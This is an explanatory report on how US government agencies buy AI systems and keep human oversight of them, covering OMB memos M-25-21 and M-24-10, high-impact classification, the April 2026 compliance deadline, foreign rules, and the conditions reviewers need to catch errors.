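# Human Oversight of AI Systems Used by Government Agencies: Requirements, Resources and Contracts

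## What is human oversight of an AI system that an agency has bought?

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to watch how the system behaves, judge whether its results are sound, and step in when they are not. Government agencies need it because they use AI to flag suspected fraud, rank cases, draft decisions and carry out tasks, and a mistake in any of these can cause somebody to lose a benefit or a licence. Agencies often buy or license such systems instead of building them. These systems are called procured AI, and the company that supplies one under contract is the vendor, even when another firm made the underlying model. US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

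*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition, describing oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that somebody holds the role, with training and a place in the organisation, so an employee who happens to notice an odd result is not performing oversight. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and putting a person somewhere in the process is not enough by itself.

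Anyone searching US federal documents on this subject needs two terms, because the federal government has called all AI "Super Intelligence", or "SI", since 29 September 2026. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but preserved legal language and historical records. The older term therefore remains in statutes and in the memos that still govern federal purchases.

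### From the statement of need to renewal

GAO divides a federal purchase into pre-award, award and post-award phases. The employees who oversee a system do most of their work after award, but decisions in the earlier phases determine much of what they can see and change. The main rules for buying AI are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-22. The rules do not cover common commercial products that include some AI, such as an ordinary word processor, but they would likely cover one that an agency uses mainly for its AI functions.

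A purchase starts when the program office, the unit that runs the service, states what it needs. At this point, OMB expects the agency to convene a team with knowledge of acquisition, IT, security, privacy, law and other fields. The team lists the risks and makes a first judgment on whether the system is likely to serve as high-impact AI, the federal category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the companion memo M-25-21, also requires every agency to have a chief AI officer, who sets up the process for judging which uses are high-impact and keeps a central record of them.

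The contracting officer, who has legal authority to sign, change and end the contract, works with program and IT staff to find a suitable product. That is the division of labour in *Generative AI and Specialized Computing Infrastructure Acquisition Resource Guide now available* (2024), a notice from the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's central purchasing. The agency then issues a solicitation, which invites vendors to make offers. Where practicable, it must disclose in the solicitation that it plans a high-impact use, and it must tell vendors what documentation they will have to provide. Before choosing, it must test the offered systems as far as practicable.

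Once the contracting officer signs, the agency loses some options for overseeing the system. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told GAO that they used an existing contract to buy generative AI to help draft plans for limiting disaster damage, because a new contract would have taken too long. The existing contract restricted the AI terms they could include, and they could not later require the vendor to test the system.

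After the agency awards the contract, the vendor configures the product and connects it to the agency's data and case software. The vendor and agency also agree on settings such as the score at which the system raises a flag. The system must pass the agency's acceptance test before the agency accepts it and pays. A system that operates as a federal information system also needs an authorisation to operate from an agency official. If the use is high-impact, OMB's M-25-21 also requires an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who took no part in the development reviews the assessment, and a named individual signs to accept the risk.

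Two more people become involved once the system is in daily use. The reviewer is the agency employee who examines individual outputs and can accept, change or reject them. The person affected, such as a claimant or permit applicant, usually first encounters the system long after the agency settled its design. For high-impact uses, that person must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

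At renewal, the agency can decide to stop using the system. In M-25-22, OMB advises agencies to set criteria for this decision and lists changes in cost, need, the vendor's terms and model performance as signals. In January 2023, for example, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) retired a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, because the tool did not improve on existing methods enough to justify its extra cost.

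### What buying changes

An agency that builds its own AI system can inspect it, freeze a version and keep the records, but an agency that buys one often needs the vendor's help to do these things. Agency officials told GAO that they often acquire AI as a service, in which the vendor supplies capabilities and outputs on a continuing basis, and most of the contracts in GAO's audit were for services. The vendor then typically runs the model on computers that it controls or rents, and the model's inputs and outputs are first recorded there. The agency therefore depends on the contract and the product's settings for its audit trail, the stored record from which it could later reconstruct a decision.

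An agency continues to depend on its vendor after the purchase because the vendor updates the system. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe this relationship with two terms from the EU's AI Act. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. The provider is responsible for design and updates from the first deployment until the system is retired. During that period, the deployer repeatedly sets up, uses and inspects the system. An agency may therefore tune its settings and find months later that the provider has changed the underlying model.

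Federal policy recognises the problem but mostly leaves the remedy to each contract. In M-25-22, OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one falls short. It also asks agencies to consider requiring notice before vendors add features. Agencies can receive features they didn't request, as when GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and the vendor included a chatbot that no stated requirement called for.

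Buying a system also changes how an agency tests it. If the agency has no access to the code, model or data of a high-impact system, OMB's M-25-21 requires it to test from outside, either by sending the service queries and observing the answers or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. Both methods can reveal errors, but the second makes the agency rely on the company whose product it is checking.

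An agency keeps its legal responsibility when it buys an AI system. M-25-21 leaves officials' existing duties in place, and the agency must offer the affected person a remedy. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, made a similar point about AI's security risks at a conference in October 2026. He compared AI to a gun in a child's hands and told the audience that "you are still responsible for the consequences" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

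### Seeing a problem and changing the result

Most definitions of oversight combine the ability to see and judge what a system does, which is oversight in the narrow sense, with the ability to intervene and change what happens. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats the two as inseparable, with review as a precondition for continuous control. That is right as a design goal, but procured systems can provide one without the other. For example, a caseworker may see that a fraud flag is wrong but have software that offers only a "confirm" button. Or a manager may have the power to switch the system off but never receive the error rates that would justify doing so.

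An intervention point is a defined moment at which a named person can approve, change, stop or reverse what the system does. Some intervention points occur in case-level review, in which a person examines a single output or decision before or after it takes effect. A reviewer's decision to depart from the output is called an override. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers real-time review the most consequential kind because a person can still act before the output takes effect (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

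In system-level oversight, people test and monitor the system as a whole, change its settings and can suspend it. They can find patterns that a caseworker correcting a single wrong flag would miss. For example, it takes figures from thousands of files to see that wrong flags cluster among seasonal workers. Gaube and colleagues divide this work into systemic oversight, which leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. For procured AI, compliance oversight makes the contracting officer an overseer too, since a vendor may refuse changes that the contract does not require.

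The two levels need to be connected because reviewers often meet a fault before it shows up in the statistics. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator who suspects a systemic fault pause the entire system without risk of reprisal. In the same checklist, the EDPS regards a system's design as deficient if it needs frequent human correction to work properly or avoid harm, and would keep the system out of production until the risks are under control.

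### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human role as "human in the loop", a phrase with several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces them to different fields. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human is a person who authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's responses are used for further training. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects to the loop metaphor. Early drawings of the loop showed a control circuit that sent signals from a machine back to its operator. Administrative decisions have no such return path by default. After an agency refuses a claim, the outcome does not routinely go back to the people and databases that supplied the information.

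Baum and Laux keep the loop vocabulary but define it with a causal test. The test is whether the process would still produce a decision if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If it would, but the person could prevent or change the decision, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can change the individual decision before it takes effect.

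In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, put officers *in the loop* of a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. An officer still chose between custody and rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS, officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Accepting an output mainly because a machine produced it is known as automation bias, and the EDPS considers decisions made this way automated in effect. Leaving the decision to an officer did not establish that anyone in Durham was exercising independent judgment.

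Advisers in Poland's public employment services were *on the loop* between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm assigned each job seeker to one of three categories, which determined the level of support, and the category stood unless an adviser overrode it. The law allowed overrides, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, made the proposal that comes closest to *out of the loop*. He suggested that AI tools should "do the work, and then report back to us", as Will reported. The tools he had in mind include AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps and use other software along the way. He would give the tools minimal privileges and continuously monitor them and the networks. No person would approve each action, but people would still set limits beforehand and inspect the results. In Baum and Laux's scheme,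 those activities are still a form of being on the loop, directed at the process and its future decisions. This system-level oversight may come too late for a case that has already gone wrong.

A single software setting can determine whether human oversight is a gate or a switch. Suppose that a system proposes to stop a payment. If a caseworker must approve the stop, the payment continues when the office is too overloaded to review the proposal. If the stop takes effect after two days unless a caseworker objects, the same overload lets every proposed stop go through unreviewed.

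### A benefits agency as an example

Consider an invented benefits agency that receives 400,000 claims a year. It buys a system that flags suspected fraud and uses a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to prompts, to summarise each flagged file. The reviewers are the agency's caseworkers. A claim takes the following route:

1. The claimant files the claim, and the agency's case software sends the data to the vendor's system.
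2. The system gives the claim a fraud score. If the score is below a set threshold, the claim goes on to ordinary processing without a fraud review.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the system flags the claim, the case software holds the payment, and the LLM writes a summary of the file.
4. A caseworker receives the flag, the summary and the original file. The caseworker clears the claim, asks the claimant for more evidence or refuses payment.
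5. The agency sends the claimant the decision and the reasons for it. A claimant who appeals gets a review by a different employee.
6. A small oversight team follows flags, overrides and appeals across all claims. It can change the threshold or suspend the flagging, in which case claims go through the agency's older checks.

The agency could truthfully tell the public that it keeps a human in the loop, since no refusal happens without a caseworker. But the hold on the payment begins automatically and the caseworker can only end it, so for the hold the caseworker is on the loop. A claimant with rent to pay may feel the delay as much as a refusal. For claims below the threshold, no reviewer checks the system's judgment. OMB counts such cases among the ways AI can create risk, since a system may affect an outcome when it "silently declines to take an action". Only the oversight team can find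 the fraud that the system misses, and only if it samples claims that the system did not flag.

The summary raises a different problem, because a caseworker who reads only that depends on the vendor's product for both the suspicion and the facts. The caseworker will not know if the LLM has left out, for example, a letter explaining a gap in earnings. Reading the whole file would let them compare the flag with the evidence. Baum and Laux distinguish judgments that people form alongside a machine from judgments that they form through it. A caseworker can move from the first to the second without any change in the official procedure.

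The workflow also does not send unclear cases to a person unless they score high. The EDPS says that a similar system, which checks welfare eligibility, should alert a human when income records conflict with the declared income or when a claimant's hardship is undocumented. The EDPS warns that systems may not hand over such cases if nobody built in a mechanism for it. The benefits agency would have to ask for that mechanism while writing its requirements.

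## What do government rules require?

The main human oversight requirements for US federal agencies are in M-25-21, a memo the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It replaced M-24-10, issued in March 2024 under President Biden, and kept much of its structure. Both memos set minimum practices for the uses of AI most likely to affect people's rights or safety, which M-25-21 calls "high-impact." If an agency concludes a use is not high-impact, it does not have to follow any of M-25-21's minimum practices for that use, including the one on human oversight.

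OMB's memo M-25-21 governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public. A claimant therefore cannot sue an agency for breaking it, but older laws on notice and appeals still apply.

### How an agency decides that a use is high-impact

A use is high-impact when the system's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights and privacy, access to government services and programs, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. OMB does not define "principal basis" further, but it says a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. Adding a reviewer therefore does not by itself remove a use from the category.

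OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in 15 categories, including the movements of robots, medical diagnosis, police risk assessments and federal hiring. One category covers applications for benefits, continued eligibility, penalties and the detection of fraud against government services. The invented benefits agency's fraud flags fall into this category.

An agency can rebut the presumption without OMB's approval. It is likely to dispute whether the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, as the list requires. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must send written documentation to the chief AI officer. The agency must also publish a summary of the determination and give OMB the documentation on request.

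### The seven minimum practices

For a high-impact use, an agency must do the following:

1. Test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment, with an independent review and a signature accepting the risk.
3. Monitor the system for poor performance and harm, with periodic human review where feasible.
4. Train, assess and oversee the people who operate the system.
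5. Ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases".
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

OMB gives the fifth practice only two sentences. It does not define "suitable" or tell agencies where in a process a person must be able to step in. Its older memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required agencies to identify the decisions and actions in which the AI could not act without additional human oversight, so an agency that did this properly would have had a list of intervention points. M-25-21 is broader in one respect, since it requires suitable oversight for every high-impact use, but an agency can comply without producing such a list.

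A fail-safe puts a system into a less harmful state when something goes wrong or nobody responds. The older memo, M-24-10, required agencies to have one whenever immediate human intervention was not practicable. The newer memo, M-25-21, requires one "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices", so an agency can now argue that the fail-safe itself is impracticable.

The difference could matter to a claimant whose payment is on hold. Suppose the benefits agency has too few caseworkers to review fraud flags promptly. A fail-safe could release the payment after ten days unless somebody has confirmed the suspicion. But if the agency has always held suspicious payments until a caseworker was free, it could argue that automatic release is inconsistent with its existing practices.

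The appeal practice also leaves details to agencies. OMB sets no deadline for a "timely" review and does not require a reviewer who took no part in the first decision. Agencies may extend an existing appeals process to cover decisions made with AI, and most benefits agencies would probably do this.

Several other duties changed between the two memos:

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
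|---|---|---|
| Operator training | Had to address problems such as automation bias | Must be periodic and specific to the system, with no mention of automation bias |
| Human review of the system | At least once a year and after significant changes | Periodic, where feasible |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Agencies had to notify the person when AI use led to it | No separate duty |
| Choice of a human instead of AI | Agencies had to offer it where practicable, with exceptions | No duty |
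| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt under certain conditions |
| Extra time to comply | OMB could grant up to one year | No extension procedure |

For someone accused of fraud, losing notice probably matters more than losing the option to choose a human over AI. M-24-10 already allowed agencies to withhold that option when they used AI solely to detect or investigate fraud. But it gave the denial of benefits as an example of a decision that required notice. A claimant who doesn't know that an algorithm raised the suspicion may not think to challenge it.

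### Waivers, pilots and national security

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing, after a risk assessment, that compliance would either increase overall risks to safety or rights, or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons.

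Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the waiver test as more permissive than the Biden administration's. Chief AI officers may now grant waivers more freely, but the text gives them no more discretion, because the two tests have the same wording, including the phrase about an unacceptable impediment. The exemption for pilots is new, as Langevin says. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must also let people opt in and out when possible, and apply the practices where practicable. OMB does not set a maximum number of cases or months, so a long pilot could affect many people before the full requirements apply.

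M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from its risk practices. M-24-10 had a similar exclusion. When OMB consulted on M-24-10, some commenters feared that agencies would cite a small national security purpose to shield immigration or law enforcement systems. OMB's response to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), says that federal law limits which systems qualify and that agencies should not make the designation lightly. Separate policies govern AI in national security systems. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of them, a presidential memo of June 2026, calls for closer partnerships with AI companies.

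### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for their high-impact uses. If a use did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" the AI functionality. M-25-21 sets no penalty for failing to do so. In its 2024 response to comments, OMB declined to commit in advance to consequences such as withholding budget approval.

Most public evidence on compliance comes from the annual inventories in which agencies list their AI uses. The 2025 inventory contained 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, more than double the 1,757 of the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that about half of them, 1,818, were in deployment or pilots.

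After the deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compared the updated inventories with answers from agencies. The VA had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. It had moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which took them outside the requirement. The Department of Labor listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records, and said it had paused or ended anything that did not meet the requirements.

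Other agencies had gaps. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring protocols were still in progress and that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements. The Departments of Homeland Security (DHS), Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update. DHS had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days.

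Agencies removed some AI uses from the high-impact category but kept them in service. The EPA did this with a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes may well have been correct, since a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But they also removed the duty to comply with the high-impact requirements just as the deadline arrived.

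Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, which had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. An agency that can reclassify a use as not high-impact has little reason to seek a waiver, which it would have to justify every year.

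Even a complete inventory entry provides little information about human oversight. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists nine risk management fields for deployed high-impact uses. Their subjects include testing, operator training, appeals and whether an appropriate fail-safe exists, and agencies answer most of them by choosing from a list. None of the fields covers who reviews the outputs, how many reviewers there are, how long they spend on a case or how often they override the system. The VA's 90 completed entries are therefore only weak evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

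OMB does not appear to have amended or replaced M-25-21 since the deadline, but individual agencies have changed their own rules. A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

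Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review, public notice or expiry date. But the directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's conditions for waiving a minimum practice should still apply. Bowman's objection is stronger for the bans, because M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses that would still apply if a ban were waived.

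### How human review can take a use out of the rules

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave agencies detailed advice on the "principal basis" test. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Kupor (2026) argued that an output generally is not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. In OPM's view, the use then falls outside the definition because the official's own review provides the justification for the decision, and human oversight alone would not exempt it.

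OMB presumes, for example, that AI for pre-employment screening is high-impact. But Kupor considers a résumé-screening tool generally not high-impact if the AI extracts and summarises the relevant documents and an official then reviews the whole application. The official must justify the decision from the underlying record and be able to reach the same result without the summary. If officials in practice approve the AI's outputs without that review, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The use is also likely to be high-impact if the AI scores candidates in a way that the certifying official cannot trace.

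OPM wanted to speed up hiring, which took 87 days on average against a target of 80. OPM's chief information officer, Starr, wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies were "overly cautious" and often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. He added that HR employees have little incentive to try AI, because they risk accusations of misuse while other parts of the agency get the benefit of faster hiring.

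Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clear instructions but criticised the result. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), he pointed out that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still fall outside the high-impact category. An AI summary or recommendation about a candidate will probably affect the hiring decision even if an official makes that decision. He also noted that several agencies had reasoned similarly in their inventories, often concluding that a tool was not high-impact if it did not directly make a decision.

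OPM's test is stricter than the reasoning in those inventories, because an official's signature is not enough. Its weakness is that the agency classifies a tool from a description of the planned workflow, while whether officials review applications independently depends on how they behave once the tool is in use. If the agency decides that the use is not high-impact, it no longer has to do the testing, operator training and monitoring that could show whether the description was true.

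Kupor partly addresses this by making accuracy checks on samples a condition for résumé screening. In the memo's model text for a determination, the agency also commits to revisiting the determination if audits show that the review is not working as documented. But agencies do not have to use the model text, and the memo gives OPM's views, not official determinations by OMB.

The benefits agency could make the same argument about refusals. A caseworker reads the full file before refusing any claim, so the flag may not be a principal basis for the refusal. But the flag is the only basis for the automatic payment hold. If a delayed payment has a significant effect on claimants, as it will for many, the use remains high-impact, and the agency would have to end the automatic hold or follow the minimum practices.

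### Other designs

The EU's AI Act divides the work between the vendor and the agency. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate to the risk, an overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
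- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This division of duties between provider and deployer suits procured AI because an agency can train its caseworkers but cannot easily add a stop function that the vendor never built.

The EU's AI Act also makes it harder for an agency to avoid the requirements by classifying a system as not high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. A listed system is exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles individuals. A fraud score based on a claimant's personal circumstances would probably count as profiling, even if a caseworker reviewed it carefully. In July 2026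 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The UK applies its test to the individual decision. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. If the decision is also significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision through profiling, and it lets ministers define meaningful involvement further by regulation. As with OPM's test, organisations have fewer duties when human review is better. But unlike M-25-21, UK data protection law gives individuals enforceable rights.

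Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker, so a system is covered even if a person signs off on the decision. A federal department completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, based on how serious and how reversible its effects are. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV the department must build defined human involvement into the decision process. Requirements for training and other safeguards also increase with the level.

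New York's LOADinG Act, as signed in December 2024, prohibited state agencies from using automated decision-making for public benefits and other decisions affecting rights or welfare without continuing "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it and have authority to approve, deny or change a decision. Agencies also had to carry out an impact assessment at least every two years. The legislature amended the act in early 2025, so state agencies should check these duties against the amended text.

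### Staff, time, authority and proof

The five designs compare as follows on four practical questions:

| Rule | Staff numbers | Time for review | Reviewer's authority | Proof that oversight works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: M-25-21 | None | "Timely" review on appeal, with no number of days | Agency must ensure "intervention" but need not specify a reviewer's powers | Operator assessment and system monitoring, with no required measure of reviewers' performance |
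| EU: AI Act | Generally none, but two people must confirm most remote biometric identifications | None | Explicit, including the power to override and stop | System documentation and monitoring, with no set test of the overseers |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act | None | None for the original review | Depends on what counts as "meaningful" | Organisation must be able to show that it complies with data protection law |
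| Canada: Directive | None | None | Grows with the impact level | Department monitors outcomes and reports on the system's effectiveness |
| New York: LOADinG Act as signed | None | None | Explicit power to approve, deny or change | Impact assessment at least every two years |

The rules are most specific about authority and training, which an agency can establish with a job description and a course. They are much less specific about time and staff, which cost money every day the system runs. No single national figure for review time would suit both a duplicate invoice, which may take two minutes, and a disability claim, which may take two hours. But regulators could have required each agency to set and publish its own figure, and none of the five rules does so.

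The EU's duty to provide "necessary support" comes closest to a staffing requirement, because an overseer with no time to read the file arguably lacks support. An agency that assigned a thousand fraud flags a day to one caseworker, even a well-trained one with full authority, would struggle to defend this as effective oversight under the EU law or meaningful review under the New York law, but neither law sets a maximum caseload.

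## What must an overseer be able to do?

A caseworker can sign a refusal without being able to notice a mistake or do anything about it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), like Gaube and colleagues, treat oversight as a way to reduce risk. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to do this reliably.

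### The four conditions

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. "Pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a procedure in which nobody considers the overseer's objections, do not count. In the benefits agency, a caseworker would have a pseudo-option if the case software accepted an override but kept the payment on hold.

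Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide well. The overseer has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what effect each would have. A caseworker should know whether irregular earnings tend to raise the fraud score, but does not need to understand the mathematics behind it.

An overseer has self-control if they can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion or a badly designed job can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If the work is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight is ineffective however conscientious the employee is.

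An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risks and give due weight to other interests. A caseworker who distrusted everyone from one neighbourhood could have full power and knowledge and use both to make the results worse.

Under this definition, oversight fails if any of the four conditions is missing. But effectiveness is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much is enough in a given setting. An agency can use their definition to decide where to look for weaknesses, but not to judge whether ten minutes per file is adequate. Their argument is also conceptual, although some experimental evidence suggests the conditions affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

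### What the person is there to do

An agency also has to decide what it wants the person for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that policymakers rarely do this when they add a human to an automated process. The three law professors identify nine roles, and one person may fill several of them:

| Role | Purpose | Example in the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and results that do not suit an unusual case | A caseworker clears a claimant whose seasonal job caused the flag |
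| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | The oversight team suspends flagging after a data fault |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | A caseworker explains a refusal in a letter |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as more than a data record | A claimant explains their circumstances to an employee |
| Accountability | Make somebody answerable for the result | A named official accepts the system's risks |
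| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | The agency mentions its reviewers whenever critics ask |
| Friction | Slow the process down | The need for a signature limits how many refusals go out each day |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | A staffing agreement protects caseworkers' posts |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A call handler enters a claimant's answers |

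These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons must know how the system reached the result, but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who only absorbs liability needs no power. Suppose the benefits agency has a clerk write refusal letters from the system's output. If the agency then tells auditors that the clerk protects claimants against wrong flags, it is relying on a power the clerk doesn't have.

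The roles can also conflict. A human decision may show a claimant more respect but be less accurate than the system's. Crootof and colleagues think this trade-off can be worthwhile but want agencies to make it openly. They are also wary of professionals who defend their jobs by saying they catch errors. That may be true, but if it isn't, claimants might gain more from better software.

The dignitary role is the hardest to test. The strong version of the argument is that a human presence alone makes a decision more humane. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more plausible, in which the person contributes something specific, such as hearing the claimant's side. An agency can check the weaker version by asking whether claimants had a chance to explain themselves and whether the explanation could have changed the decision.

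### When the overseer takes the blame

Making an overseer accountable for a result is legitimate only if they have some control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happens when people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

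One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off backup cooling pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Plant managers had also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects that this account leaves out the people who designed the control room and managed the plant.

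In a case closer to government procurement, the US Navy destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. According to Crootof and colleagues, the captain had switched an error-prone new navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. The display showing which station controlled the steering was so small that two helmsmen misread the situation. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

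A caseworker could end up in a similar position. Suppose the LLM's summary omits a letter that explains a gap in earnings, the caseworker has three minutes to review the file, and the claimant wrongly loses a month's benefit. The caseworker's name is on the refusal. The managers who set the caseload and the vendor that designed the summary had more control over the error, but their names aren't in the file.

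Sterz and colleagues also treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility. An agency that denies its reviewers the time or information to find errors therefore has weaker moral grounds for blaming them, though the law may assign responsibility differently.

### Conditions an agency can check

An agency can examine the files, software, deadlines and targets its reviewers work with, though it cannot observe their intentions directly. Five conditions cover most of what Sterz and colleagues require.

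Reviewers need more than the AI's summary. For a fraud flag, they need the original file, the main reasons for the score and the system's known errors. Warning signs include logs in which caseworkers decide without opening the original documents, and refusal letters that repeat the summary's wording. Even with the whole file, a reviewer who sees the score first may mainly notice evidence that fits it. An agency could hide the score until the caseworker has recorded a view, but it would also need to mix some unflagged claims into the fraud queue. Otherwise hiding the score would do little, because caseworkers would know that every file in the queue had been flagged.

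They also need enough time to use that information. If a typical file takes ten minutes to read and the median decision takes 40 seconds, most reviewers are not reading the file. Longer times are weaker evidence that reviewers are reading it, because a file can be open while the caseworker answers the phone. Agencies should also compare decisions made early and late in a shift, since reviewers pay less attention after a long run of similar cases.

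A reviewer needs subject knowledge to recognise when a plausible output is wrong. An experienced caseworker may know that fruit pickers often have three employers in one summer, while a new recruit may see three employers as evidence of fraud. Reviewers may lack this knowledge if they cannot explain in their own words why they agreed with a flag, or if two of them often reach different results on the same file. Training can help, especially if it includes real examples of the system's errors.

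Overriding the system must not be harder for the reviewer than agreeing with it. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to file a report after each override may avoid overriding even when they should. The agency can check for this by counting the steps each choice takes. If agreeing takes one click and overriding takes a form and a supervisor's approval, the software favours agreement. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference and still leave a record. Poland's job advisers had the legal authority to override, but their managers sometimes discouraged them from using it.

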